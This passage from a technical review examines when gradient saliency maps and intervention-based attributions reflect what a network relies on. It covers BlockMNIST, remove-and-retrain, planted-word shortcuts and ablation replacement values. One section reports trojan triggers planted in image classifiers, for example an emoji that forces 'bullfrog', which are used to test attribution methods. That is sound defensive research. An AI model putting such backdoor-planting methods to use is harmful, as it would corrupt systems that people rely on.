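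The factor p(1 − p) shrinks as a probability saturates, from 0.25 when p is 0.5 to about 0.00004 for the earlier photograph of the fireboat. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025) gives an extreme case in which a network recognised an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵. The Grad-CAM map for the logit highlighted the animal, but the map for the probability did not. In exact arithmetic, brightening the whole map would undo a common factor, but ordinary 32-bit arithmetic rounds a probability that close to 1 to exactly 1, which makes p(1 − p) zero.

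Cai keeps the map from vanishing by differentiating z_c + ln p_c, the logit plus the log probability. But this brings back the problem with the shared term, because adding h to every logit changes the score by h. For a very confident network, ln p_c contributes almost nothing to the gradient, so the map is nearly the plain logit map.

The log-odds, ln(p_c / (1 − p_c)), avoid both problems. Their gradient is exactly the weighted contrast, without the factor p(1 − p). A program can compute them directly from the logits, as z_c minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of the rival logits, without subtracting a rounded probability from 1. Saturation in earlier layers remains a problem, because it flattens the logits themselves.

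For one picture, the probability, its logarithm and the log-odds all rank the inputs the same way, because their gradients are positive multiples of each other. This helps explain a result in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, where Lerma and Lucas (2023) compared probabilities with their logarithms. In their example, Grad-CAM maps looked almost the same for both scores, but maps from a method that adds up gradients along a path differed. The multiple changes from point to point along a path, so different scores give more weight to different parts of it.

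### Outputs that pass through a decoder

Networks that estimate an angle usually return two numbers, intended as its sine and cosine. A fixed final step, the decoder, converts the pair into an angle and uses only the pair's direction. The pairs (0.6, 0.8) and (1.2, 1.6) therefore represent the same angle. Zaqy and Bent (2026), in *Attribution Through the Decoder*, point out that multiplying both numbers by any positive function of the input leaves every predicted angle the same but changes the gradients of the raw outputs. They propose differentiating the decoded angle θ instead. If the raw outputs are s and c, then

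∂θ/∂xᵢ = (c × ∂s/∂xᵢ − s × ∂c/∂xᵢ) / (s² + c²)

One of their examples has two inputs, a and b, and the raw outputs s = eᵇ sin a and c = eᵇ cos a. The decoded angle is a, and b affects only the length of the vector (s, c). When a is 90° and b is 0, the outputs are s = 1 and c = 0, and the gradient of s with respect to (a, b) is (0, 1). A map of the raw sine output would therefore highlight b and miss a, even though only a changes the angle. The formula gives (1, 0), which is the gradient of the decoded angle.

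To measure the error, Zaqy and Bent made pictures in which one half encoded a direction and the other encoded only the length of the raw output. Separate branches of the network processed the two halves, so the length half could not affect the decoded prediction. In Grad-CAM maps based on the size of the raw outputs' gradients, about 50 percent of the total score fell on the length half when the prediction was an angle, and 72 percent when it was a direction in three dimensions. In maps of the decoded prediction, almost none did. The separate branches make this an unusually hard case for the raw outputs. When a single network processed the whole picture, the two kinds of Grad-CAM map differed by less than one percentage point.

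Many real networks rescale their raw outputs to a fixed length, which removes this error, but another remains if we differentiate the sum of the outputs, as is common. For an angle, this sum is sin θ + cos θ, which reaches its maximum at 45°. Its derivative with respect to θ is zero there, so the map is blank even if some inputs strongly affect the angle.

Zaqy and Bent compared three ways of scoring pixels for a network that estimates an object's rotation. They deleted the top-ranked pixels and measured how far the predicted rotation moved. The average movement was 63.0° for the score using all the derivatives of the decoded rotation, 48.9° for the sum of the raw outputs, and 49.2° for a single number computed from the decoded rotation. That single number is unaffected by anything the decoder discards, but it performed about the same as the raw sum. For networks that estimated the time of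 day from photographs of plants, the pixels highlighted by decoded Grad-CAM maps were more influential than those highlighted by raw maps in two networks and less influential in two others.

### Rescaling a network's internal weights

Researchers also use gradients with respect to a network's weights, for instance to decide which parts to remove. These gradients depend on how the weights represent the network's computation. Kim studied attention heads, the parts of a transformer that control how much information each token receives from the others. A head multiplies the data by one set of weights to get queries and by another to get keys, and these affect the output only through their products. Multiplying the query weights by a constant and dividing the key weights by it therefore leaves the network's predictions unchanged.

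If a head has a single query weight of 2 and a single key weight of 3, and its output is their product times an input x, then the output at x = 1 is 6. Its derivative is 3 with respect to the query weight and 2 with respect to the key weight. Multiplying the query weight by 10 and dividing the key weight by 10 leaves the output at 6 but changes the derivatives to 0.3 and 20. The norm of the head's weight gradient rises from 3.6 to 20. Kim proves that if every head has nonzero gradients for both sets of weights, choosing a scaling constant for each head can put the heads in any order by gradient size.

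In 66 tests on attention layers in language classifiers, Kim rescaled the heads, confirmed that no predicted label had changed, and compared the three heads with the largest gradients before and after. The median overlap was one head in three. Kim also tested removing the 15 percent of heads with the smallest gradients across a whole network. In the most extreme case, two versions of a film-review sentiment classifier each lost 22 heads, four of which differed between the versions. Accuracy was then 50.92 percent, close to chance, in one version and 94.84 percent in the other.

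Kim chose the rescalings for the tests, and the weights in the public models were already fairly well balanced. Milder rescalings still changed which heads were removed. The resulting gap in accuracy stayed below one percentage point on film reviews but reached about 18 points on two other language tasks. Removing each head in turn and measuring the effect gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests.

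None of this applies to saliency maps over the inputs. An input gradient depends only on the outputs for nearly identical inputs, and rescaling the weights does not change those outputs. In the small example, the slope with respect to x is 6 for both pairs of weights. The study by Kim is therefore not evidence that saliency maps are unreliable.

Multiplying an internal activation by a constant and adjusting the next layer to compensate leaves the network's predictions unchanged but divides the gradient with respect to that activation by the constant. Grad-CAM multiplies activations by their gradients, so the constant cancels. It also cancels in gradient estimates of patching effects, which are the effects of replacing an internal value with one from another run.

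The input gradient at a given point depends only on the function from the chosen input coordinates to the chosen output score. The table applies this to each kind of change, including re-encodings of the input.

| Change | What it preserves | Does the input gradient move? |
|---|---|---|
| Shift each input by a constant and correct the first layer | All logits and probabilities | No |
| Rescale or mix the inputs and correct the first layer | All logits and probabilities | Yes, and the ranking can change |
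| Add h(x) to every logit | All probabilities and logit differences | Yes for a logit, by ∇h; no for a probability or logit difference |
| Use the log-odds instead of the probability | The probability, in another form | Yes, but every entry changes by the same positive factor, so the ranking stays the same |
| Multiply the raw sine and cosine outputs by a positive function of the input | The decoded angle | Yes in general for a raw output; no for the angle |
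| Multiply query weights by a constant and divide key weights by it | All logits and probabilities | No, although weight gradients change |
| Rescale an internal activation and correct the next layer | All logits and probabilities | No, although the activation's gradient changes |

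## Experiments in which the inputs a network relies on are known

The algebra of re-encoding shows which changes can alter a saliency map, but not whether the map of an ordinary trained network highlights the inputs that the network relies on. Yasin, Hare and Marcu (2024), in *Is Saliency Really Captured By Gradient?*, accept that gradients measure sensitivity but report experiments in which gradients did not always highlight the important features. Judging such a result requires knowing independently which features are important, and nobody has a way to know this for most networks. Several research groups have therefore built datasets in which only certain inputs reveal the label. They train a network on the data, confirm that it uses those inputs, and then check whether the saliency map highlights them.

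### Digits next to an uninformative block

In *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) built a dataset called BlockMNIST. Each image consists of two square blocks, one above the other. The signal block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The null block contains a square with lines across it for both classes, so it carries no information about the class. The two blocks appear in random order.

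The researchers trained a convolutional network (an 18-layer ResNet) and a fully connected network on this data. The networks classified 99.99 percent of new images correctly, which is impossible without using the digit. When the researchers set every pixel of the null block to zero, the predicted class stayed the same for almost every image. The null block was therefore not necessary for the decision, relative to a baseline of zero. Yet the gradient maps of both networks highlighted the null block as well as the digit.

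Shah and his co-authors call their explanation feature leakage. The digit is at the top of half the training images and at the bottom of the other half, so the network has to respond to digit strokes in either place. When the digit is at the bottom, the gradient at the top shows how the score would change if traces of a digit began to appear there. The map for one image therefore highlights places where the evidence occurs in other images.

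To test this explanation, the researchers made a second dataset in which the digit was always at the top. Gradient maps of ordinary networks trained on this dataset highlighted the digit but not the null block. The lines in the null block had not changed, so the earlier highlights must have come from the possibility of a digit appearing there. The researchers found the same pattern with other pairs of digits and with all ten. They also ruled out noise left over from the random starting weights, because the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

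A small example shows how leakage arises. Suppose an input consists of ten numbers. One of the first five is 1 for the first class or −1 for the second, and the other nine are 0. A network can classify every input correctly with the sign of

f(x) = x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + x₅

If x₃ is 1 and the rest are 0, then f = 1. Only x₃ is necessary relative to a baseline of 0, because the other inputs are already 0. The gradient is 1 for each of the first five inputs and 0 for the last five, so it separates the positions that can carry evidence from those that never do, but it doesn't show which position carries the evidence in this example.

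Shah and colleagues prove a more general version. In their theorem, the input consists of d blocks with a little noise in each, and the signal is in one of the first d/2. The network has a single hidden layer with infinitely many ReLUs. Earlier mathematical work shows that if training such a network converges, it ends at a max-margin classifier, which separates the two classes by the widest possible gap for weights of a fixed total size. Shah and colleagues prove that there is a max-margin classifier whose gradient, for every input, has the same nonzero size on each of the first d/2 blocks and is zero on the rest. They don't prove that training always finds this classifier, but when they trained a network with 10,000 hidden units on the ten-number data, it gave equal weight to all five possible positions, as in the theorem.

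Gradient times input would solve the ten-number example, since it gives 0 to every input that is 0. But the null block in BlockMNIST isn't blank, so multiplying by the input doesn't zero it out. Four more elaborate methods also highlighted the null block in ordinary networks: integrated gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, guided backpropagation and SmoothGrad.

Occlusion, which covers one small patch at a time and records how the output changes, also highlighted the null block. This is surprising because occlusion intervenes on the image. Its highlights suggest that covering parts of the null block did change the network's score, even though blanking the whole block almost never changed the class. If so, the null block was necessary for the exact score but not for the decision. BlockMNIST therefore shows that people will go wrong if they read the gradient map as showing what determined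 the class, but it doesn't show that the gradient was wrong about the score.

Adversarial training removed the leakage, and the gradient maps highlighted the digit and left the null block dark. The ten-number example suggests why. An attacker who can change every number by 0.35 can lower each of the first five, which takes the sum from 1 to −0.75 and flips the class. A network can resist this attack by ignoring any number between −0.35 and 0.35 and moving every other number 0.35 closer to zero before adding them. After the attack, x₃ is 0.65 and contributes 0.30, while the other four contribute nothing, so the class stays the same. At the original input, the gradient of this network is 1 for x₃ and 0 for the other nine numbers.

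In the experiment, the map of a network trained to withstand input changes of up to 0.35 highlighted only the position with the signal. Shah and colleagues leave to later work the general question of how robustness reduces leakage. Adversarial training produces a different network, so it can't correct the map of an ordinary network already in use.

### Removing pixels and retraining

For real photographs, nobody knows in advance which pixels a network relies on. One test is to erase the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how far accuracy falls, but accuracy may also fall because the network has never seen pictures with so many pixels missing. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. An ordinary ResNet-50 classified 76.68 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but only 0.5 percent after the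 researchers replaced a random 90 percent of the pixels with the average colour. New networks trained on pictures altered this way reached 63.53 percent, so the remaining pixels still held most of the information needed for the task.

Their test, remove-and-retrain or ROAR, therefore has four steps:

1. Rank the pixels of every training and test picture with the method under test.
2. Replace the top 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent with the average colour.
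3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered pictures, five for each setting.
4. Measure their accuracy on the altered test pictures.

A better ranking should make accuracy fall faster. For comparison, Hooker and her co-authors included a random ranking and an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

On ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, the plain gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation did no better than the random ranking. SmoothGrad, which here averaged the gradients of 15 noisy copies of each image, did worse than a single gradient. Two variants, one that averages the squared gradients and one that takes their variance, did far better than random. A possible reason is that positive and negative gradients cancel when averaged. For example, gradients of 3 and −3 average to 0, but their squares average to 9.

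These results date from 2018 and concern one network design. A more fundamental objection is that retraining measures how much information remains in the data, whereas a saliency map is supposed to describe the original network. Suppose a picture contains two equally informative patches and the original network uses only the first. A good map ranks the first patch highest. If that patch is removed, a new network can learn to use the second, so accuracy doesn't fall and the map appears to have failed. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy can hide a good ranking and that the retrained network is not the one that produced the map.

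The artificial data that they used to validate the test illustrates the objection, although they draw the opposite lesson from it. Each of 16 inputs has the form

xᵢ = aᵢz/10 + dᵢη + ε/10

where the label depends only on whether z is positive, and η and ε are noise. The number aᵢ is nonzero for only four inputs, so only those four carry information about the label. The researchers fitted a linear model and removed inputs in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it held steady until all 12 were gone and the informative inputs began to disappear.

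Hooker and her co-authors conclude that the test without retraining wrongly rewards a bad ranking. That is true if the question is which inputs contain the information. But the noise η appears in all 16 inputs and is much stronger than the signal, so a linear model fitted to all 16 can use the uninformative inputs to estimate the noise and subtract it. If the original model relied on those inputs in this way, removing them would spoil the subtraction and accuracy would be expected to fall quickly, as it did. A retrained model can learn to cancel the noise using only the four informative inputs.

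*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) also points out that a retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. If a map marks exactly the pixels of a bird, removing them leaves a bird-shaped hole, and a new network might recognise the bird from its outline. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps, so a good score can partly reflect a map's texture. A ranking based only on the data can score well too, as one did in the tests of tangent spaces.

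Shah and colleagues adapted the method to compare the top and bottom of the same ranking. Their score, DiffROAR, is

accuracy after retraining on the top k percent of pixels − accuracy after retraining on the bottom k percent

with all other pixels set to zero. A random ranking scores zero on average. A positive score means that the pixels with large gradients are more useful for the task than the pixels with small ones.

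| Network and pictures | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, house numbers | positive | more strongly positive |
| Fully connected, clothing | close to zero for most values of k | positive |
| ResNet-50, small photographs (CIFAR-10) | negative when k is below 40 | positive |
| ResNet-18, larger photographs (ImageNet-10) | negative when k is below 40 | positive |

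New networks learned more from the pixels with the smallest gradients than from those with the largest for the two ordinary ResNets. Three other convolutional designs gave similar results. With 20 percent of the pixels kept, ordinary networks of these three designs scored about −5, 2 and 1 percentage points, while adversarially trained ones scored about 15.

DiffROAR still measures what a new network can learn from the remaining pixels. Shah and his co-authors call this its main limitation and, in its defense, cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features. They also ran the comparison without retraining, which tests the original network, but on pictures that are mostly blank. The ResNets gave the same result, but the ordinary fully connected networks now passed along with the robust ones. The evidence against ordinary gradients is therefore more consistent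 for the ResNets than for the fully connected networks.

### Planted words

In text, researchers can plant a word that settles the label and then check directly that a network follows it. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, did this with three collections: short film reviews, film reviews about ten times longer, and Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. They invented words that don't occur in the originals and used them to create three kinds of shortcut:

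- **Single word.** One invented word means label 0, and another means label 1.
- **Word in context.** The same words determine the label only if a third invented word is also present.
- **Ordered pair.** Both words are present, and whichever comes first determines the label.

To create an example, they took a real text, inserted the words at random positions and set the label according to the shortcut, regardless of what the text said. These examples made each collection 20 percent larger. They then trained two kinds of network on the mixture, BERT (an early transformer from 2018) and an LSTM (an older design that reads a text one word at a time).

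The researchers verified reliance by testing the networks on texts that all contained a shortcut. The networks trained on the mixture gave the planted answer at least 99.7 percent of the time. Networks trained only on the original texts were right 50 percent of the time, as expected from guessing, so nothing else in these texts could have revealed the label. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by at most 0.6 percentage points. The results were very similar in a further test, when the researchers chose the shortcut to contradict the text's original label.

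If a network gives the planted answer in nearly every text, that is strong evidence that it relies on the shortcut. When each shortcut is a single word, exchanging one for the other should then change the network's decision in nearly every text, which would make the planted word individually necessary for the decision, relative to the other planted word.

A network represents each word as a long list of numbers, its embedding, so the gradient for a word is also a list. To draw a saliency map over words, a researcher has to reduce each gradient to one number. One common choice is the norm, the square root of the sum of the squares. Another is the mean. Suppose the gradient is (3, −3, 0.5, −0.5) for one word and (0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2) for another. The first word ranks far higher by the norm (4.3 against 0.4), but the second ranks higher by the mean (0.2 against 0).

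The norm is also easier to interpret, because it is the fastest rate at which the output can change as the word's embedding moves a small distance. The mean measures how the output changes when every number in the embedding rises by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any particular change of word. Rotating the embedding coordinates leaves the norm the same but can make the mean positive, negative or zero.

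Bastings and her co-authors measured precision, the share of planted words among a map's top-ranked words. They counted only the top word for single-word shortcuts and the top two for the others. The ranges below cover the three collections:

| Method | BERT, single word | BERT, two words | LSTM, single word | LSTM, two words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, norm | 0.99 | 0.87–1.00 | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.56 |
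| Gradient, mean | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.25–0.59 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.31–0.58 | 1.00 | 0.35–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.69–0.99 | 0.47–0.71 | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 |
| LIME | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 |

The figures for integrated gradients use logits, with mask tokens as the baseline for BERT and zeros for the LSTM. LIME used 3,000 altered copies of each text.

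On BERT, the norm of the plain gradient found the planted words almost every time, and it beat every other method on the two-word shortcuts. The mean of the same gradients found fewer than half. Bastings and colleagues say this explains why Pezeshkpour and co-authors, who used the mean, found single planted words in film reviews only 12 to 13 percent of the time. A researcher who tried only the mean would have concluded that gradients can't find what BERT relies on, even though the gradients contained that information before they were averaged.

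The ranking of methods changed with the network. On the LSTM, the norm usually found only one word of a pair, while gradient times input found every single-word shortcut but was less reliable on pairs. Bastings and her co-authors suggest, but didn't test, that BERT's gradients may be less noisy because it has residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output.

Integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline. For single planted words in the longer film reviews, precision on BERT was 0.99 with mask symbols as the baseline but 0.28 with padding symbols. Using probabilities instead of logits changed the results of integrated gradients but made little difference to the plain gradient, as expected when the logit is the log-odds of two classes.

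These results show that a large gradient can identify an input that a network is known to rely on. But they all come from a single training run per setting and from networks that were already small in 2021, and they don't establish that the norm would work as well on the much larger language models of 2026 or on shortcuts that are harder to locate than a word.

### Claims about game-playing agents

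Researchers who study agents often use saliency maps to support broader claims, such as claims about an agent's goals. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 such claims from 11 papers about networks that play Atari games. Only three of the claims came with a further experiment, and none of the 21 based on gradient maps did.

The researchers tested three claims of their own with software that lets them change the state of a game and then draws the new screen, so the picture looks normal instead of having blurred or erased pixels. They compared three kinds of map, made by computing gradients, blurring small regions, or masking whole objects.

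In Breakout, a player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks. Agents sometimes open a tunnel through the wall of bricks, and saliency maps made by blurring parts of the screen highlight the area around it. Atrey and her co-authors tested whether this highlight shows that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. If it does, the highlight should follow the tunnel when the bricks move sideways. The highlight weakened when they moved the bricks to the left and strengthened when they moved them to the right. Reflecting the bricks, ball and paddle together didn't preserve the pattern either. Because the highlight depended on where the tunnel was, it was poor evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

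The second test concerned Amidar, a game similar to Pac-Man. The displayed score was often as bright on the maps as the player's figure, so the agent might have been using the score to track its place in a memorised route. The researchers fixed the displayed score, counted it down, reset it at intervals or replaced it with random numbers. All four changes altered the rewards the agent earned, usually because it died early. The agent therefore relied on the score display, as the maps had suggested.

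The score's brightness on the map followed nearly the same course in every version of the game, whether the agent did well or badly, so the map didn't show how the agent used the score or which changes would harm the agent. For the gradient maps, the correlation between the change in brightness and the change in reward was 0.26 to 0.29 for the three interventions with a reported value. This is slightly higher than for the other two kinds of map but accounts for only about 7 to 8 percent of the variation.

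The third claim was that enemies become brighter on the gradient maps as they approach the player because the agent has learned to watch for them. In ordinary play, the correlation between distance and brightness was between −0.06 and −0.15 for the five enemies, so nearer enemies were at most slightly brighter. When the researchers moved the enemies, they reported a slope and a correlation of exactly zero for all five. Exact zeros suggest that brightness didn't vary at all in this test, which could mean that the response was flat or that the measurement detected nothing.

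Atrey and colleagues recommend using saliency maps to suggest hypotheses and using interventions to test them. Their experiments mainly concern what people take a highlighted object to mean. For the score, the map highlighted an input that the agent relied on but did not explain the agent's behaviour.

### Planted image triggers and edited photographs

Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted shortcuts called trojans in networks that classify photographs. The pattern that sets off a trojan is called its trigger. In one example, the researchers taught a network to answer "bullfrog" whenever a picture contained a smiling emoji, by adding the emoji to about 1 in 3,000 training pictures and relabelling those pictures. Four of the triggers, including the emoji, were small square patches. When the researchers inserted these patches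 into new pictures, the network gave the planted answer 92 to 98 percent of the time, and in those cases the patch caused the change in the answer.

The researchers then applied 16 attribution methods to pictures that contained a patch and measured how well each map matched the patch's position. Most of the methods struggled to outperform an edge detector, even though the patch was clearly visible. This result describes the methods as a group, not the plain gradient in particular. The measure may also be too strict, because a network might recognise an emoji from part of it, and a map that highlighted only that part would score poorly.

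A saliency map's match with a known region can differ greatly from the effect of an intervention. In *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (July 2026), Kuturin, Sotnikov and colleagues trained a detector to distinguish photographs in customer reviews from AI-generated ones. They wanted to know whether a map could serve as evidence when someone disputes the detector's verdict. They used 60 entirely AI-generated pictures and 200 photographs in which an AI tool had edited one region, each with a mask of the region the tool was asked to change.

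They judged each map in two ways. First, they blurred the regions of a picture in the order the map ranked them and recorded the average drop in the detector's logit, minus the drop for a random ranking. Second, they measured how well the map picked out the pixels inside the edit mask. The controls included a central blob that does not depend on the detector.

| Map | Extra drop, edited photographs | Extra drop, generated pictures | Match with edit mask |
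|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.176 | 0.113 | 0.256 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.128 | 0.069 | 0.197 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.119 | 0.069 | 0.180 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.006 | −0.042 | 0.112 |
| Central blob | 0.037 | −0.058 | 0.462 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0.170 |

SmoothGrad and integrated gradients clearly beat the random ranking on the blurring test for both kinds of picture. They found regions that affected the detector, though less effectively than occlusion did. But they matched the edit masks barely better than chance. The central blob had the opposite result, because edits tend to be near the middle of a photograph. Grad-CAM did no better than random on either test. The study didn't include the plain gradient.

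The edit mask is a weak standard for judging what the detector relied on. The detector flagged only 75 of the 200 edited photographs, so in most cases the edit didn't lead it to call the picture fake. The editing tools also changed pixels outside the mask, and in half of the photographs these made up at least 17.5 percent of the changed area. Signs of AI generation can also be spread over a whole picture. A map that misses the mask may therefore still show correctly what the detector relied on, and the blurring test is more relevant to causal necessity.

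The results also depended on the detector. An earlier version had called 96 of 100 edited photographs real, and no map beat the random ranking on them. Kuturin and colleagues attribute this to the detector's nearly constant output. They also made random changes to a picture and compared the measured effects with those predicted from the maps. Integrated gradients had an error of 3.31, while maps that ignored the detector had errors of about 1.1 to 1.2. A map can therefore rank regions usefully but predict the size of their effects poorly.

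### When gradients found the input

A gradient shows where a little new evidence would change the score, but people who use a saliency map usually want to know where the existing evidence is. These locations differ in BlockMNIST because the digit could appear in either block. They coincide when the digit is always in the top block, since no evidence ever appears in the bottom one. They also coincide after adversarial training, which makes the network unresponsive to faint traces of a digit. Plain gradients highlighted the digit in both cases.

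This explanation doesn't fully account for the results with planted words. The words appeared at random positions, much as the digits moved between blocks, so feature leakage might have made BERT's gradients highlight ordinary words where a planted word could have been. Instead, the norm of the gradient picked out the planted words. One possible reason is that a small change to an ordinary word's embedding doesn't make it resemble a planted word, so BERT may respond little to the change, whereas a faint stroke in an image already resembles part of a digit. Neither study tested this. Gradient maps can therefore be misleading when the informative inputs change position, but they aren't always, and a method's success on one kind of network is weak evidence that it will work on another.

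## What interventions establish, and where they also depend on choices

In most of the experiments with known inputs, researchers judged saliency maps by intervening. Each intervention replaces the original value with a particular new one, and a different replacement might have changed the result. Supporters of the stricter view judge gradients against interventions, so it matters how much the results depend on the choice of replacement.

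### Choosing the replacement value

Much of the evidence on replacement values comes from language models, where researchers overwrite internal components, such as attention heads, and measure the damage. They call this ablation. Suppose a component's activation a is 1 for half of all inputs and 3 for the other half, and the network's output is a². The output is then 1 or 9. We can overwrite a in several ways:

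| Replacement | Value written in | Output afterwards | Average squared change in output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 0 | 41 |
| Resampled | a from a randomly chosen input | 1 or 9 | 32 |
| Mean | 2 | 4 | 17 |
| Optimal | √5, about 2.24 | 5 | 16 |

Each row tests the same component in a different way. Zero replacement removes both the component's average level and its variation around that level, while mean replacement removes only the variation, as *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains. Resampling tests the effect of giving the component a value from another input. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that zero is an arbitrary value to the model. In this example, a is never 0 in normal use.

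The last row follows a 2024 proposal by Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*. They want to know how well the network could do without any information from the component, so they replace it with the constant that does the least damage on average:

a* = the constant a that minimises the average loss between the altered output and the original output

Li and Janson distinguish two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of the information the component's value carried about the input. Spoofing is damage from the replacement itself, which may suggest a different input or conflict with the rest of the network's activations. Any replacement chosen without regard to the input deletes the same information, so they attribute all damage beyond the minimum such a replacement can cause to spoofing. In the example, spoofing accounts for 25 of the 41 units of damage from replacing the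 value with zero.

They tested this on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, with sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which should continue with "John". For the median component, optimal replacement did 11 percent as much damage as zero replacement, 18 percent as much as resampling and 33 percent as much as replacement with the mean. They attribute most of the damage that the usual methods measure here to the replacement value.

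The optimal value can be as unnatural as zero. In the example it is √5, which the component never takes. It also minimises average damage over a task, so it doesn't establish what a single prediction depended on. For an input with a = 1, the optimal value changes the output from 1 to 5, a larger change than the mean causes.

The choice of replacement value can matter more for sufficiency than for necessity. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tested this on circuits, which are sets of components thought to produce a behaviour. When a circuit was removed, results differed by at most seven percentage points between zero, mean and resampled values. When only the circuit was kept and everything else was replaced, 33 percent of predictions survived with zeros, 5 percent with means and 3 percent with resampled values. The choice also affects comparisons between attribution methods. According to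 *Matryoshka attribution*, gradient methods that do well when the replacement comes from another input do much worse when it is zero.

### Masked inputs that resemble something else

A convolutional network needs a complete rectangle of pixels, so researchers who want to remove part of a photograph often paint that part black. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out randomly chosen square patches of a flatworm photograph, and a ResNet-50 then classified it as a crossword puzzle. Scattered black squares look like a crossword, so the new label probably came from the mask and not from the loss of any part of the worm.

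Across many photographs, the ResNet's answers had little to do with the picture once a quarter of it was blacked out. This made a common test of explanations uninformative for the ResNet. The test removes the regions an explanation ranks highest and measures how quickly the answer changes, but a random ranking changed the ResNet's answers about as quickly as a ranking computed from the network itself. Jain and colleagues then used a vision transformer, which treats a picture as a set of patches, so they could leave out the removed patches instead of blacking them out. A ranking computed from the transformer changed its answers fastest, while a random ranking changed few of them.

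The flatworm's patches were necessary for the ResNet's answer when compared with black patches, but it is a mistake to treat blacking out a patch as equivalent to removing it.

Text has the same problem. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, altered the important words in film-review sentences and checked whether the results were still normal text for a language model. They counted a sentence as abnormal if the model assigned it a lower probability than it assigned to 99 percent of the original sentences. For off-the-shelf Gemma-2b, replacing words with a mask symbol made 93–99 percent of sentences abnormal, and deleting words made 20–81 percent abnormal. When another language model filled the gaps with fluent words, the figure could be as low as 1–2 percent. For a copy of Gemma-2b fine-tuned on the reviews, no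 method made more than 2.3 percent of sentences abnormal, so whether a replacement is unnatural depends on the model as well as the text.

Removing a word can leave abnormal text, which can change the output for reasons unrelated to that word. For example, *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) notes that such text can make a model refuse to answer. A fluent replacement avoids this problem but introduces new content. Changing "dull" to "gripping" tests the effect of swapping the two words, not the effect of removing "dull".

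Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh also used fluent replacements to compare attribution methods. They masked the words that each method ranked highest and had the second model rewrite them to change the fine-tuned model's answer. On short film reviews, changing the answer required masking an average of 33.5 percent of the text when words were ranked by gradient norm, 44.6 percent when they were chosen at random, and 45.7 percent when they were ranked by integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros. On news articles, no method did much better than random. Because the replacements were written to change the answer, the test shows which words can change it, not which words typically would.

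### Faithfulness relative to a family of interventions

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, include the choice of intervention in their definition of a faithful attribution. An attribution is faithful for a given model, a stated family of interventions and a tolerance ξ if it meets two conditions. The first, agreement, requires that for every intervention in the family,

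|measured change in the output − change predicted from the attribution| ≤ ξ

The other condition, validity, requires that the model was trained on inputs altered by these interventions, or that its training explicitly prepared it for them.

Under this definition, the same gradient can be faithful for one family and not for another. For the saturating function 1 − exp(−5x) at x = 1, with a tolerance of 0.01, the gradient agrees with the effect of lowering x by 0.1 (an error of 0.001) but not with the effect of setting x to 0 (an error of 0.96). Madsen and colleagues fault gradients for lack of agreement, because people usually care about larger changes than those gradients describe. They fault occlusion and SHAP for lack of validity, because the usual replacement values are unlike the training data.

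The language model Steerling-8B was trained to fill in masked words, so masking a word gives it a kind of input it saw in training. Its score for a word is the measured change in a logit when the mask replaces that word, so the score matches the effect of masking a single word by construction. The scores need not predict the effect of masking a pair. If either of two words can support the answer without the other, both get a score of zero, although masking both may change the answer. A faithful attribution can show that words are jointly necessary only if the interventions include masking groups of words.

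Training on inputs with parts missing can also make interventions valid for other networks. Jain and colleagues retrained the ResNet on pictures with half the patches missing, after which it took much more masking to change its answers. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) reports that training language classifiers on texts with missing words nearly eliminated the differences between methods of removing words. But as with remove-and-retrain, the retrained network is not the one whose prediction needed explaining.

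Requiring validity is sensible for finding out what would happen if evidence were missing, but too strict for checking whether black stickers could fool the ResNet.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

Activation patching takes its replacement values from another run of the same network. Mueller gives the example of "The manager", which should continue with "is", and "The managers", which should continue with "are". A researcher runs the plural version and stores one component's activation. They then run the singular version with the stored activation substituted for that component's, and measure how much the logit for "are" rises relative to the logit for "is".

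The component then has a value that it takes in normal use, but that value may never have occurred together with the values in the rest of the network. The result also depends on which pair of prompts researchers choose. *Beyond Patching* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that different contrasting prompts for the same task can lead researchers to systematically different circuits.

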